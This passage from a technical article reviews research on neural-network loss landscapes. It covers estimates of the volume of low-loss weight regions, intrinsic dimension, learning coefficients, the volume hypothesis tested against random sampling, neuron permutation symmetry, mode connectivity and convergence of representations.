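The axes of a real network's region are unknown, so Scherlis and Belrose approximate them by how sensitive the network is to each weight. For large networks, they use the running averages of squared gradients that Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, already stores. In a test network with 4,810 weights, this gave much larger estimates, which are almost certainly better because overestimates are so rare. To their surprise, a full matrix that also includes interactions between weights hardly improved on the original method.

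Some regions extend without limit, like the band in the two-weight example. If a pixel is blank in every image, the weights attached to it can take any value. Scherlis and Belrose therefore measure a region's volume as the probability that the program's randomly drawn starting weights fall inside it.

For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate a probability of

1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8)

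that a random initialization falls within 0.01 nats of the trained network. Multiplying the exponent by log₂ 10, which is about 3.32, converts this to 1.2 billion bits, or roughly 39 bits per weight. A standard 32-bit number format would store the whole network exactly in fewer bits. That is possible because the starting distribution makes large weights improbable: a weight five standard deviations from zero costs about 18 bits more than a weight at zero. Part of the 39 bits may also come from the undershoot.

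The estimator underestimates the volume, so the true figure is almost certainly no more than 39 bits per weight and could be much less. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth. If nine-tenths of the figure were error, the probability would still be 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^7). But the error could be larger than that, because the method gives only a lower bound on the volume, and proving that the low-loss region is small would require an upper bound.

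The low-loss region is also larger than this neighbourhood. Reordering the units of a hidden layer gives a different point in weight space that computes the same function, and 1,000 units have about 10^2,568 orderings. Those 2,568 orders of magnitude are negligible next to 360 million, but networks that reach a similar loss with different predictions could add far more. The Pythia figure is therefore compatible with only a minute fraction of weight space having low loss, but does not establish it. The counting argument for random labels does give an upper limit on that fraction, though only as an average over lists of labels.

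### Searching a random slice

In *How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks*, Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021) measured how many directions the weights must be free to move in for training to reach low loss. They drew starting weights as usual, then picked d random directions in the space of all D weights. Training adjusted only d numbers, each setting how far to move along one direction. Their threshold training dimension is the smallest d at which nearly all such runs reach a given loss.

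A random slice will meet a flat set if their dimensions add up to at least that of the whole space, and will otherwise miss it. In ordinary space, for example, a randomly placed line will meet a plane but miss another line. If the million-weight example has a flat solution set of 999,000 dimensions, a random slice with 1,000 dimensions meets it with probability one, and a slice with 999 misses it with probability one. A search over 1,000 numbers can therefore find a solution that a random draw from the full space would come close to only once in 10^2000 attempts, though picking points at random within the slice would still be hopeless.

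Low-loss regions are curved and have thickness, so Larsen and colleagues use Gaussian width instead of dimension. The directions from the starting weights to every point in the region form a set on a sphere of radius 1. They take a random vector with D standard normal components, measure how far the set extends along it, and average half that extent over many such vectors. A k-dimensional ball of radius 1 has a width of about √k, so the squared width plays the role of dimension.

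A result called Gordon's escape theorem connects the width to random slices. Write w for the width and k for D − d, the number of dimensions the slice lacks. If k is greater than w², the slice misses the region with probability at least

1 − 3.5 exp(−(k/√(k+1) − w)² / 18)

With 10,000 weights and a set whose squared width is 5,000, the threshold is 10,000 − 5,000 = 5,000 dimensions. A slice with 4,000 dimensions misses the set with a probability of at least 72%, and one with 3,000 misses it with a probability of at least 99.97%. Above the threshold a hit is likely, but the proof covers only sets that are convex on the sphere. For other sets, it shows only that the slice is likely to meet the convex hull, which is the set with its gaps and hollows filled in.

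The experiments used small image classifiers, and those for CIFAR-10 had 25,600, 66,500 and 272,500 weights. The success rate rose sharply from 0% to 100% as the slice's dimension d increased, and the threshold was higher for higher target accuracies. Larsen and colleagues describe the thresholds as a small fraction of the number of weights. The largest slice they tested had 4,096 dimensions, so the thresholds they observed were at most 16% of the number of weights in the smallest CIFAR-10 network and 1.5% in the largest.

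Gordon's inequality, in the form given above, guarantees nothing when the threshold is below about 9.5√D, which is roughly 1,500 for the smallest network and 5,000 for the largest. For thresholds that low, the evidence of a sharp transition comes from the experiments.

The threshold also depends on where the slice starts, because a random slice is more likely to hit a low-loss region from nearby. Larsen and colleagues generally needed fewer dimensions to reach high accuracy when they trained all the weights for a few steps before restricting the search. When they took the directions from a complete earlier training run, 20 to 60 dimensions were enough for full accuracy. Those directions already contain information about where a solution lies, so this result does not measure the size of the low-loss region.

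Li and co-authors introduced this kind of experiment in 2018 and called the threshold the intrinsic dimension of a task. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the smallest dimension at which a random slice meets the solution set with probability one. If the solution set is a flat plane in three-dimensional space, the intrinsic dimension is 1. If it is the surface of a sphere, which is also two-dimensional, the intrinsic dimension is 3, because a random line or plane can miss the sphere.

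The strict definition of intrinsic dimension is therefore sensitive to weight penalties. If training must choose exact solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights, the solution set becomes bounded and its intrinsic dimension jumps to the full number of weights. Araya and colleagues suggest accepting either a small chance of missing the solution set or a small error in the solution. Li and co-authors implicitly accepted such an error by requiring only a certain accuracy.

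They also prove bounds for a student network that learns to reproduce a teacher network. With ten inputs, 20 hidden units in the teacher and 100 in the student, the student has 1,200 weights and an intrinsic dimension between 260 and 320. The theorem assumes unlimited data, but the threshold measured in an experiment with 15,000 examples also fell in this range. With 30 or 50 inputs, the measured threshold exceeded the upper bound. Gradient descent can miss a solution that a slice contains, so measured thresholds can overstate the dimension a slice needs to contain one.

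### How quickly the region shrinks

The local learning coefficient describes how the volume of the target changes as the loss threshold gets stricter. Let V(c) be the volume of the region near a minimum where the loss exceeds the minimum by less than c. For small c, and apart from a possible logarithmic factor,

V(c) ∝ c^λ

where λ is the coefficient. Halving c multiplies the volume by 2^−λ, so λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the region each time the tolerance halves.

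*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) illustrates this with two losses that have a minimum at (0, 0). For w1² + w2², the low-loss region is a disc whose area is proportional to c, so λ is 1. For w1² w2⁴, the region is a cross with long arms, and λ is 1/4. If both weights lie between −1 and 1 and the tolerance c is 10^−8, the disc covers less than a hundred-millionth of the square and the cross covers about 2%.

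λ is D/2 at every minimum where the loss curves upwards in all directions. Flat directions lower λ. In the example with 1,000 constraints and a squared-error loss, the loss curves upwards in only 1,000 of the million directions, so λ is 500 rather than 500,000. Making the loss threshold ten times stricter then makes the low-loss region 10^500 times smaller.

Lau and colleagues estimate λ for a trained network by taking noisy gradient steps while a restoring force keeps the weights near the minimum. They measure how far the average loss rises above its value at the minimum, then multiply this rise by n/ln(n), where n is the number of examples. The estimates agreed with theory for linear networks with up to 100 million weights. For ResNet18, an image classifier, the true values are unknown, so they only compare runs with one another. Higher learning rates and smaller batches led to lower estimates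 of λ, even though most of the runs reached a training loss of zero. The choice of learning rate can therefore affect which part of the low-loss region a run reaches.

The coefficient measures how fast a region's volume shrinks, so two regions with the same coefficient can have very different volumes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, stresses that the coefficient describes the volume immediately around the minimum. Perturbations of realistic size may go beyond the range where the formula holds.

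Scherlis and Belrose found that their volume estimate for Pythia shrank roughly as c^(D/2), as it would if no direction were flat. They suggest that this happens because they used KL divergence in place of the loss, or because the starting distribution limits how much flat directions can contribute. The undershoot could also cause this scaling. Nearly every random direction has some component along a steep axis, so r shrinks as the square root of c, and r^D shrinks as c^(D/2) even if most axes are flat.

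### Comparing the target with the basin

The table applies all four measures to the example with a million weights and 1,000 constraints, assuming flat constraints and squared-error loss. It also shows the separate effects of tightening the tolerance until only 0.1% of starts satisfy each constraint and of adding a million weights that don't affect the output.

| Measure | Original | Tighter tolerance | Idle weights added |
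|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension of exact solutions | 999,000 of 1,000,000 | 999,000 of 1,000,000 | 1,999,000 of 2,000,000 |
| Probability of drawing low loss | 10^−2000 | 10^−3000 | 10^−2000 |
| Threshold training dimension | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Local learning coefficient | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Only the probability gives the ratio used in Flint's definition. If training succeeds from almost every random start, the basin has a probability close to 1, and the ratio of basin to target in the original case is about 10^2000. The ratio of their dimensions is barely above 1 when the target is the set of exact solutions, and exactly 1 when it is the low-loss region. The threshold training dimension and the learning coefficient do not compare two sets. The threshold training dimension measures how few directions a search needs, and the learning coefficient measures how fast the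 ratio grows as the loss threshold falls.

Measuring by probability also answers part of the objection about dummy variables. Idle weights can take any value in both the basin and the target, so they don't change the ratio. Weight decay would pull them to zero, but that affects the ratio only if the observer's target requires them to be zero.

The ratio still depends on how the program draws the weights, as the two-weight example showed. The standard initialization is the least arbitrary choice because training runs start from it. Under that distribution, training on random labels meets the size requirement by an enormous margin. For real labels and for language models, the published volume estimates also suggest that the requirement is met, but they do not set an upper limit on the target's size.

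## Gradient descent compared with random sampling of weights

Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same training set but give different answers on other examples. A network generalizes if it also does well on these test examples. Gradient descent usually produces networks that generalize, and researchers disagree about why. Its updates might favor weights that generalize. Alternatively, such weights might fill most of the low-loss region, so that almost any method of reaching the region would find them. Generalization would then be due mostly to the architecture, which determines the function that each weight setting computes.

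Whether gradient descent does better than random sampling can depend on the test inputs, as the cat-and-dog classifier shows. Its training inputs are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and it classifies both correctly whenever w1 is larger than the absolute value of w2. The weights that satisfy this condition form a wedge covering a quarter of the plane. If the test animals are a cat with inputs (1, 3) and a dog with inputs (−1, 3), weights drawn from the wedge without favouring any direction classify each animal correctly about 70% of the time. Gradient descent eventually gets both right because it turns the weights towards (1, 0), the middle of the wedge. If the test inputs are instead (3, 1) and (−3, 1), all weights in the wedge classify both animals correctly, so gradient descent has no advantage.

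Given enough time, a program that draws random weights until it finds some that fit the data would also meet Flint's definition, because it can still find weights that fit after its current guess is overwritten. Comparing it with gradient descent therefore shows which part of the target set each method reaches.

### Versions of the volume hypothesis

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed the volume hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. According to this hypothesis, networks generalize because good solutions occupy much more of weight space than bad ones. Researchers have since interpreted the idea in several ways.

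In the strong version that Scherlis and Belrose describe, training draws weights from a Bayesian posterior. The probability density of ending at a given setting is then proportional to

(density of that setting at initialization) × e^(−loss)

Scherlis and Belrose think that training probably does not sample a real network's weights from the posterior. If it did, then given two settings of the weights that are equally likely as starting points and have losses of 1 and 3, training would be about seven times as likely to end at the one with the lower loss. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added noise, does sample from the posterior in principle, but only after unrealistically long runs. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) also fails to match the posterior inside a region where the loss curves more steeply in some directions than in others.

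They find a weaker version more realistic, in which the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the region's probability at initialization. A region ten times as probable should end up with ten times as many runs, wherever in the region they stop. This version can't be used to predict the test accuracy of the cat-and-dog classifier, which has only one low-loss region, because that accuracy depends on where in the wedge a run stops.

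*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) defines the hypothesis as the claim that weights with low test error occupy a large volume among the weights with no training errors. This claim is only about weight space, so it could be true even if volume had no effect on which weights gradient descent finds. Random sampling can test it directly.

### Guess and Check

The simplest test uses an algorithm that Chiang and colleagues call Guess and Check. It draws all the weights at random, and draws them all again if the network does not fit the training data. Each guess is independent of the others, so the accepted weights are a fair sample of those that fit.

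To show that bad solutions exist, Chiang and colleagues used SGD with a "poisoned" loss to find small networks that fit 11 training examples but failed on five test examples. SGD with the ordinary loss does not normally end at such solutions. Chiang and colleagues then trained networks with several methods that use no gradients, including Guess and Check. They found that, with few training examples, these methods reached test accuracy comparable to that of SGD, and concluded that the tendency to generalize does not depend strongly on the optimizer.

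Huang and co-authors, whose volume estimator Scherlis and Belrose adapted, had reached a similar conclusion in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2020). They trained an image classifier with 13 methods, 11 of them gradient methods, and every resulting network generalized far better than a linear model. But this is weaker evidence than Guess and Check provides, because the optimizers could all be biased toward the same solutions.

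Mingard and co-authors argued in 2021 that SGD is approximately a Bayesian sampler of functions. On this view, SGD finds each function about as often as one would by drawing random networks and keeping those that fit the training data. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the argument does not carry over to practical networks because it relies on an approximation for infinitely wide ones.

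Peleg and Hein also repeated the Guess and Check comparison and found a flaw in the original. Chiang and colleagues had drawn SGD's starting weights uniformly from between −1 and 1, a larger scale than usual. Large weights produce large outputs, so by the time a network labels every training example correctly, its loss is low and its gradients are so small that SGD nearly stops.

The cat-and-dog classifier behaves the same way. Starting from weights (1, −0.9) with a learning rate of 0.1, it correctly classifies the test cat with inputs (1, 3) after 15 steps. Starting from (100, −90), which points in the same direction and also fits the training data, it would need about 10^42 steps.

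In one experiment, Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 networks from SGD and 2,000 from Guess and Check, all of which correctly classified 16 images of the handwritten digits 0 and 7. With the starting weights used by Chiang and colleagues, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for Guess and Check. With a standard initialization, the SGD average rose to 96.3%. Guess and Check did not improve, because rescaling a layer of these ReLU networks changes the size of the outputs but not the predicted labels.

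Chiang and colleagues compared networks with similar losses, after normalizing the losses to remove the effect of large weights. Peleg and Hein found that properly initialized SGD reaches much lower normalized losses than Guess and Check, so few networks from the two methods can be compared at the same loss. When they stopped SGD after one pass through the data, its losses were in the same range as those of Guess and Check, and its networks still generalized better.

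Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found, which already fit the training data. Further training raised test accuracy in almost every case. They conclude that networks that generalize as well as those from SGD occupy only a small part of the volume of weight space that fits the training data.

Their evidence covers only very small problems, with two classes and at most 32 training examples. A network that labelled 32 examples at random would get them all right about once in 4.3 billion draws. With ten classes, it would do so once in 10^32 draws, so larger problems need another way to measure volume.

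### Density estimates that favour the hypothesis

Methods from statistical physics can estimate volumes of weight space too small for random sampling to find. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied one of these methods to a small network that learned a spiral dataset. Entropy here means the logarithm of the volume of weights with a given training and test performance. Among the weights with no training errors, those with the highest entropy had very high test accuracy.

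*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to four machine-learning tasks and estimated the volume of weight space at each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the highest-entropy weights generally did better on test data than the weights found by SGD and other conventional methods. If the estimates are right, weights drawn at random from the low-loss region would often generalize better than weights found by gradient descent.

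The advantage was larger in narrower networks, and in one example it faded when Yang and colleagues increased the width to 1,000 units. The same researchers reported a larger advantage in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025). In grokking, a network fits its training data early but begins to generalize only much later. They found that in such cases gradient methods can trap a network among weights that fit the training data without generalizing, much as rapid cooling traps a liquid as a glass.

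The contrast with Peleg and Hein may come partly from the condition for accepting a network. Yang and colleagues consider weights with low training loss, whereas Guess and Check accepts any weights with no training errors. If the weights in the cat-and-dog example can have a length of at most 5, accepting only those with a loss below 0.04 leaves a narrower wedge, and every setting in it labels the test animals (1, 3) and (−1, 3) correctly. The cutoff rules out weights that mislabel these animals, which gradient descent would otherwise do. Varying only this condition would show how much it matters for real networks.

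### Counting networks with binary weights

Pakman and colleagues proposed that the size of the training set explains the disagreement. They used networks in which each weight is either +1 or −1, so a network with N weights has 2^N possible settings, and volumes can be measured by counting settings. Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings that get A training images and Q test images right. The most common value of Q among settings that fit every training image gives the test accuracy to expect from Guess and Check.

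A plain random walk through the settings would spend nearly all its time at common accuracies and would practically never fit 600 images. The Wang–Landau walk discourages visits to common accuracies while it learns how common they are. It begins with an estimate of 1 for every g(A, Q) and repeats these steps:

1. Propose flipping a few randomly chosen weights, and compute the new A and Q.
2. Accept the flip with probability min(1, g(current pair) / g(proposed pair)), using the current estimates.
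3. Multiply the estimate for the pair it now occupies by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718.

If the proposed pair appears 1,000 times as common as the current one, the walk accepts the move with probability 1/1,000. It always accepts a move to a rarer pair. Once the walk has visited all the pairs about equally often, the program replaces f with its square root and continues with finer corrections. When f is almost 1 and the visits remain even, the estimates are nearly proportional to the true counts.

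To save time, Pakman and colleagues considered only settings with at most five training errors and test accuracy within a ten-point range around the peak. They divided this range among several walkers that sometimes exchanged networks. The longest run took 645 hours.

The base network had 75,958 weights, a deeper one had 76,282 and a wider one had 151,862. Each training set held 30, 300 or 600 images from MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST (clothing), divided equally among ten classes. For comparison, the researchers trained the same networks by a version of gradient descent that stores real-valued weights but uses only their signs to compute outputs. The table shows test accuracies in percent. GD uses the whole training set at each step, and SGD uses small batches.

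| Images | Network | MNIST random | MNIST GD | MNIST SGD | Fashion random | Fashion GD | Fashion SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Base | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| 30 | Deeper | 29.5 | 55.2 | 46.2 | 32.4 | 53.6 | 49.9 |
| 30 | Wider | 30.9 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 33.4 | 61.2 | 59.0 |
| 300 | Base | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| 300 | Deeper | 70.5 | 78.8 | 77.0 | 61.5 | 72.8 | 67.6 |
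| 300 | Wider | 68.7 | 84.1 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 76.9 |
| 600 | Base | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |
| 600 | Deeper | 72.9 | 85.5 | 80.0 | 65.6 | 71.0 | 72.4 |
| 600 | Wider | 77.1 | 89.0 | 87.3 | 68.1 | 79.6 | 79.8 |

Gradient descent's average lead over random sampling falls from 27 percentage points with 30 images to 14 with 300 and 11 with 600. Gradient descent is ahead in every comparison, and with 600 images its lead ranges from 5.4 to 13.5 points. Between 300 and 600 images, SGD's lead grows slightly in three of the six cases, though by less than the variation between runs.

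On MNIST, GD's lead declines only when it is measured in percentage points. The base network makes 1.7 times as many test errors under random sampling as under GD with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio also rises for the deeper network and the wider one, but on Fashion-MNIST it falls for all three.

Pakman and colleagues also found that test accuracies cluster more tightly around the peak as the training set grows. Among weights that fit the training set, a ten-point lead is therefore probably rarer with 600 images than with 30.

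Training set size explains at most part of the disagreement between the earlier results. Pakman and colleagues place the experiments of Yang and colleagues in a "high sample regime", but those experiments included training sets of 40, 250 and 730 examples. These sizes are largely within the range where random sampling did worse in every comparison in the table. The rest of the disagreement must come from differences in the tasks, the type of weights or the condition for accepting a network.

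In binary networks, every weight setting has equal probability, so researchers don't have to choose a measure of volume. But these networks leave out features that matter in ordinary networks, such as the scale of the weights, which greatly affected SGD in Peleg and Hein's experiments. Pakman and colleagues present their networks as a way to isolate geometric effects and do not claim to model large-scale training.

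The trend up to 600 images is not enough to tell whether the gap would close with millions. If the largest models cannot fit all their data, as Liu and colleagues suggest, a hypothesis about weights with no training errors does not apply to them. A version based on a loss threshold could still apply, but nobody has a comparable count for networks of that size.

### Width and depth

If the architecture were responsible for generalization, changing its width or depth should affect random sampling in much the same way as gradient descent. Peleg and Hein found that widening a network improved SGD but had little effect on random sampling (Guess and Check) or on the probability that a random network fits the data. They attribute the improvement to SGD, which found solutions with larger margins, with the training images further from the boundary between classes. Adding layers made Guess and Check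 worse and either harmed SGD or left it unchanged, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful when data are plentiful.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander et al., 2025) proves results for matrix factorization, a simpler problem in which the weights are matrices whose product has to match a partly known target matrix. Guess and Check generalizes worse as the matrices get wider, and is provably inferior to gradient descent in this case, but it generalizes better as the number of matrices grows.

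A two-by-two table suggests why width matters. Suppose the top row is 1 and 2, the bottom-left entry is 3, and the bottom-right entry is missing. At width 1, the table is a column of two numbers times a row of two numbers, so the missing entry must be 6. At large widths, each entry is a sum of many random products, and the entries become nearly independent. Random weights that fit the three known entries therefore barely help predict the fourth.

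The experiments do not agree on a general rule:

| Source | Random sampling in wider networks | Random sampling in deeper networks |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Not tested | Better |
| Peleg and Hein | Mostly unchanged | Worse |
| Pakman and colleagues | Slightly better in five of six cases | Mixed |
| Alexander and co-authors | Worse | Better |

These studies use different tasks and ways of drawing weights, so the effect of width or depth may not belong to the architecture alone.

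### Simplicity bias

Pakman and colleagues argue that simplicity bias, the tendency of random weights to produce simple functions, is a more basic explanation than volume because it causes the large volumes of good solutions. Many weight settings compute the same function, and some functions have vastly more settings than others. Pérez and co-authors (2019) found evidence that the probability that random weights produce a function falls exponentially with the length of the function's shortest description. Mingard and co-authors (2025) weakened this bias by changing the networks, which then generalized worse.

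Simplicity bias would explain why Guess and Check can generalize. Suppose a random network computes the correct function with probability p. Guess and Check then needs at most about 1/p guesses on average, so it behaves roughly as if choosing among 1/p candidate functions. The number of training examples needed to rule out bad candidates grows with the logarithm of 1/p. If p is one in a million, a standard bound implies that about 170 examples are enough for a 95% chance of a test error below 10%. The number of weights affects this result only through p.

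The objection is strongest against the version of the hypothesis defined by test error. Whether a solution generalizes depends on the test data, as the cat-and-dog example showed, so the training set and architecture alone cannot make a volume "good". Simplicity bias can be defined without test data, but it helps only when the correct function is simple. The version that compares low-loss regions avoids the objection because it does not use test error.

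Explaining generalization by simplicity instead of volume still attributes it to the architecture. Guess and Check and SGD use the same architecture and therefore share its simplicity bias. That bias alone cannot explain why SGD reached 96.3% accuracy in Peleg and Hein's experiment while Guess and Check reached only about 83%.

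## What runs with different random seeds have in common

The 96.3% test accuracy of SGD in Peleg and Hein's experiment is an average over 2,000 networks, so it doesn't show how similar the networks are to each other. Whether two runs with different seeds end in the same place depends on how finely an observer describes it. Because a target set can have many members, an observer could describe the end of a run by the network's exact weights, its internal activity, its answers to particular inputs, or only how many answers are right. Training has a target at one of these levels if runs are more alike at that level at the end than at the start, and if a perturbation doesn't undo the similarity.

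### Reordering neurons

Take a network with one input x and two hidden ReLU units, whose outputs it adds together. The first unit multiplies x by 1 and the second multiplies it by −1, so the network computes

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

which is the absolute value of x. If the units trade places, the first input weight becomes −1 and the second becomes 1, but the sum is the same for every x. Two runs could end at these two points and have learned exactly the same function.

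Any hidden layer allows such swaps, as long as each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number of equivalent orderings at about 10^3,498 for a network with three layers of 512 units, and about 10^55,109 for ResNet50, an image classifier. The seed determines which ordering a run ends with. Two runs can therefore learn the same function with different weights, so exact weights are too detailed to describe what runs have in common.

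### Averaging two networks

One way to test whether two networks differ by more than the order of their units is to compute the loss along the straight line between their weights. The loss barrier is the highest loss on that line minus the average loss at its two ends.

Suppose the two-unit network has two training examples, with inputs 1 and −1 and a desired output of 1 for both, and its loss is the average squared error. Both orderings of the units have zero loss. A quarter of the way from one to the other, the input weights are 0.5 and −0.5, both outputs are 0.5, and the loss is 0.25. Halfway, both input weights are 0, the network outputs 0 for every input, and the loss is 1. The barrier is therefore 1, although the two networks compute the same function. Swapping the units in one of them removes the barrier.

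Networks from separate runs usually have a barrier between them too. Entezari and co-authors conjectured in 2021 that this is because the networks order their units differently, and that the units of most SGD solutions can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two. The reordered solutions would then all lie in a single, roughly convex region of low loss. Ainsworth and colleagues call this region a basin, though it is not a basin of attraction.

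Nobody can test the conjecture by trying 10^3,498 orderings, so Ainsworth and colleagues developed three shortcuts. The first records how strongly each unit responds to the training data and pairs up the units of the two networks that respond most alike. Fast algorithms can find the best pairing exactly, because this is the same problem as assigning workers to jobs. The second compares the weights and ignores the data. Reordering one layer changes how the next layer's weights line up, and no known fast algorithm finds the best overall ordering. The program instead finds the best ordering for one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, until nothing improves. This takes from a few seconds to a few minutes. The third searches for the ordering that gives the averaged network the lowest loss. It leaves the lowest barriers but needs far more computation.

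Ainsworth and colleagues used these methods to reduce the barrier between two independently trained ResNets to zero on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, matching lowered the barrier but did not remove it.

Width seems to matter a great deal. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier successes needed very wide networks, such as a ResNet-20 widened 32 times, which has roughly a thousand times as many weights. It also finds that widening alone makes a barrier-free straight line between two networks much more likely. A zero barrier between two very wide networks is therefore weaker evidence about neuron ordering than it first appears.

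Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed low-loss weights that no reordering of units can connect by a barrier-free line, so the conjecture can hold only for solutions that SGD tends to find. Networks also have symmetries besides reordering. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the function unchanged. Transformers have still other symmetries, and *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) cites recent work that extends the method to them. Averaging can work badly even for well-matched networks, because the activity of the averaged units varies too little from input to input. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) credits Jordan and co-authors with showing this and with a repair that rescales the activity.

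Most of this evidence concerns pairs of networks, while the conjecture requires one consistent ordering for all networks. If networks B and C each match A, there may still be a barrier between B and C. Ainsworth and colleagues' method for larger groups reorders each network to bring it closer to the average of the others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) objects that this average may have a high loss.

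### Curved paths

A bent path can sometimes avoid the barrier on a straight line, but not in the two-unit example. Zero loss there requires one positive and one negative input weight, so the first weight must pass through zero for the units to trade places. When it is zero, the network can respond to only one of its two examples, and the loss is at least 0.5.

A third unit, with incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 0, makes the swap possible. The first unit's outgoing weight can shrink to 0 while the third unit's grows to 1, keeping the output the same. The first unit's incoming weight can then move from 1 to −1 without affecting the output, and the first unit can replace the second in the same way. The second unit's incoming weight then moves to 1, and the second unit replaces the third. The first two units have now swapped roles, and the loss was zero throughout. This matches the earlier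 result that the exact solutions of a two-layer network form one connected set once it has extra units.

In 2018, Draxler et al. and Garipov et al. constructed curved low-loss paths between large, independently trained networks. Later work suggests that such paths connect most or all low-loss solutions. If so, these solutions form a single connected region, and knowing that a run ended there adds nothing to knowing that its loss is low. A straight path with no loss barrier is a stricter condition, so finding one between two runs is more informative.

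### When a run commits to a region

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle and co-authors tested when the outcome of a training run becomes fixed. They trained a network for a while, copied it, continued training the copies on different random batches, and measured the barrier along the straight line between the finished networks. They report that if standard image classifiers are copied after an early point in training, the copies still end up with different weights, but no barrier separates them.

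Different batches disturb a run at every step, by an amount the experimenter doesn't choose. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) instead made a single change of known size. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, copied it, changed the weights of one copy, and trained both on identical batches with deterministic software. Without the change, the two copies end up identical. The sizes below are relative to the overall size of the network's starting weights.

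| When the change came | Size of the change | Barrier between the finished networks |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.01% | Large |
| At the start | One weight, by less than hardware noise | Above zero |
| 0.5% of the way through | 0.01% | Much smaller |
| 50% of the way through | Below 10% | None |
| 50% of the way through | 10% | Above zero |
| During fine-tuning of a pretrained ResNet-50 | 0.001% to 1% | 0.00 to 0.01 |

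In a run of 25,000 steps, 0.5% is only 125 steps. The changed networks still reached the usual loss, and test accuracy stayed between 88% and 90% across all the ResNet settings in the study. A small change early in training therefore affects which solution a run finds but has little effect on that solution's loss or accuracy.

The last row comes from fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network further on a new task. Even there, the exact weights were unpredictable. In one setting, the two finished copies were 39.4 units apart after a change of 0.001%, and 40.4 units apart after a change a thousand times larger. Both pairs had a barrier of zero.

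Matching neurons did not lower the ResNet-20 barriers. Kwok and colleagues take this as a sign that the copies had learned different functions, although they cannot rule out that a better matching exists. Their networks were also much narrower than those in which matching had removed barriers completely. Using a shallower, wider network and raising the learning rate more slowly at the start made training more stable but did not eliminate the early sensitivity. More pretraining does not always help either. When they fine-tuned the language model BERT on a question-answering task, the most heavily pretrained version had the largest barriers.

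Neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially, as small differences would in the chaos that the name "butterfly effect" suggests. Even so, repeating a seed may not reproduce a run. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) pretrained a language model again from its own seed on other hardware. After the same safety training, the original and retrained models agreed on which prompts to refuse barely more than models with different seeds do.

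### Internal representations

Networks with different weights may still organize their inputs in the same way. A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers that one of its layers produces for that input. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common method of comparing representations, measures the similarity between the representations of every pair of inputs within each network, then scores how well the two networks' similarities match. A score of 1 means a perfect match. Reordering the neurons does not change the score because it does not change these similarities.

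Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small networks on handwritten digits from identical starting weights. One network learned the digits 0–4 and then 5–9, the other learned them in the opposite order, and both then trained on the same mixture of all ten. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks' accuracies came within 0.2 percentage points of each other. In those 16 pairs, representational similarity (CKA) averaged 0.86 over two layers, and the networks gave different answers to about 3% of the test images. In a longer experiment with five pairs, 50,000 further steps of identical training did not bring the representations closer together. Simple classifiers trained to identify the digit from either representation did equally well when they had plenty of labelled examples. The experiment varied task order, not the seed, and Mutlu does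 not claim that it generalizes to other networks.

In 2024, Huh and co-authors proposed a much broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge, even if they have different architectures and learn from different data, such as images and text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that researchers disagree about what the representations converge to. If the hypothesis is right, the starting conditions that lead to the target would include many different training programs as well as many starting weights.

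Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that deeper or wider networks can score higher on similarity measures just because they are larger. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores expected by chance, estimated by shuffling. After the correction, the convergence seen in measures of overall structure, such as CKA, largely disappeared. Networks still agreed on which inputs are close neighbours, but not on how close. For example, two networks might both place "dog" nearest to "cat", at a distance of 1, while one places "truck" at a distance of 5 from "cat" and the other at 50.

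Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed the overall convergence because it was applied to the highest score among many pairs of layers. They consider the question open. The dispute is also about whether a shared representation would reflect a single underlying reality, an inference that *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) rejects. A target set only requires that models converge on something, so it doesn't depend on whether that inference holds.

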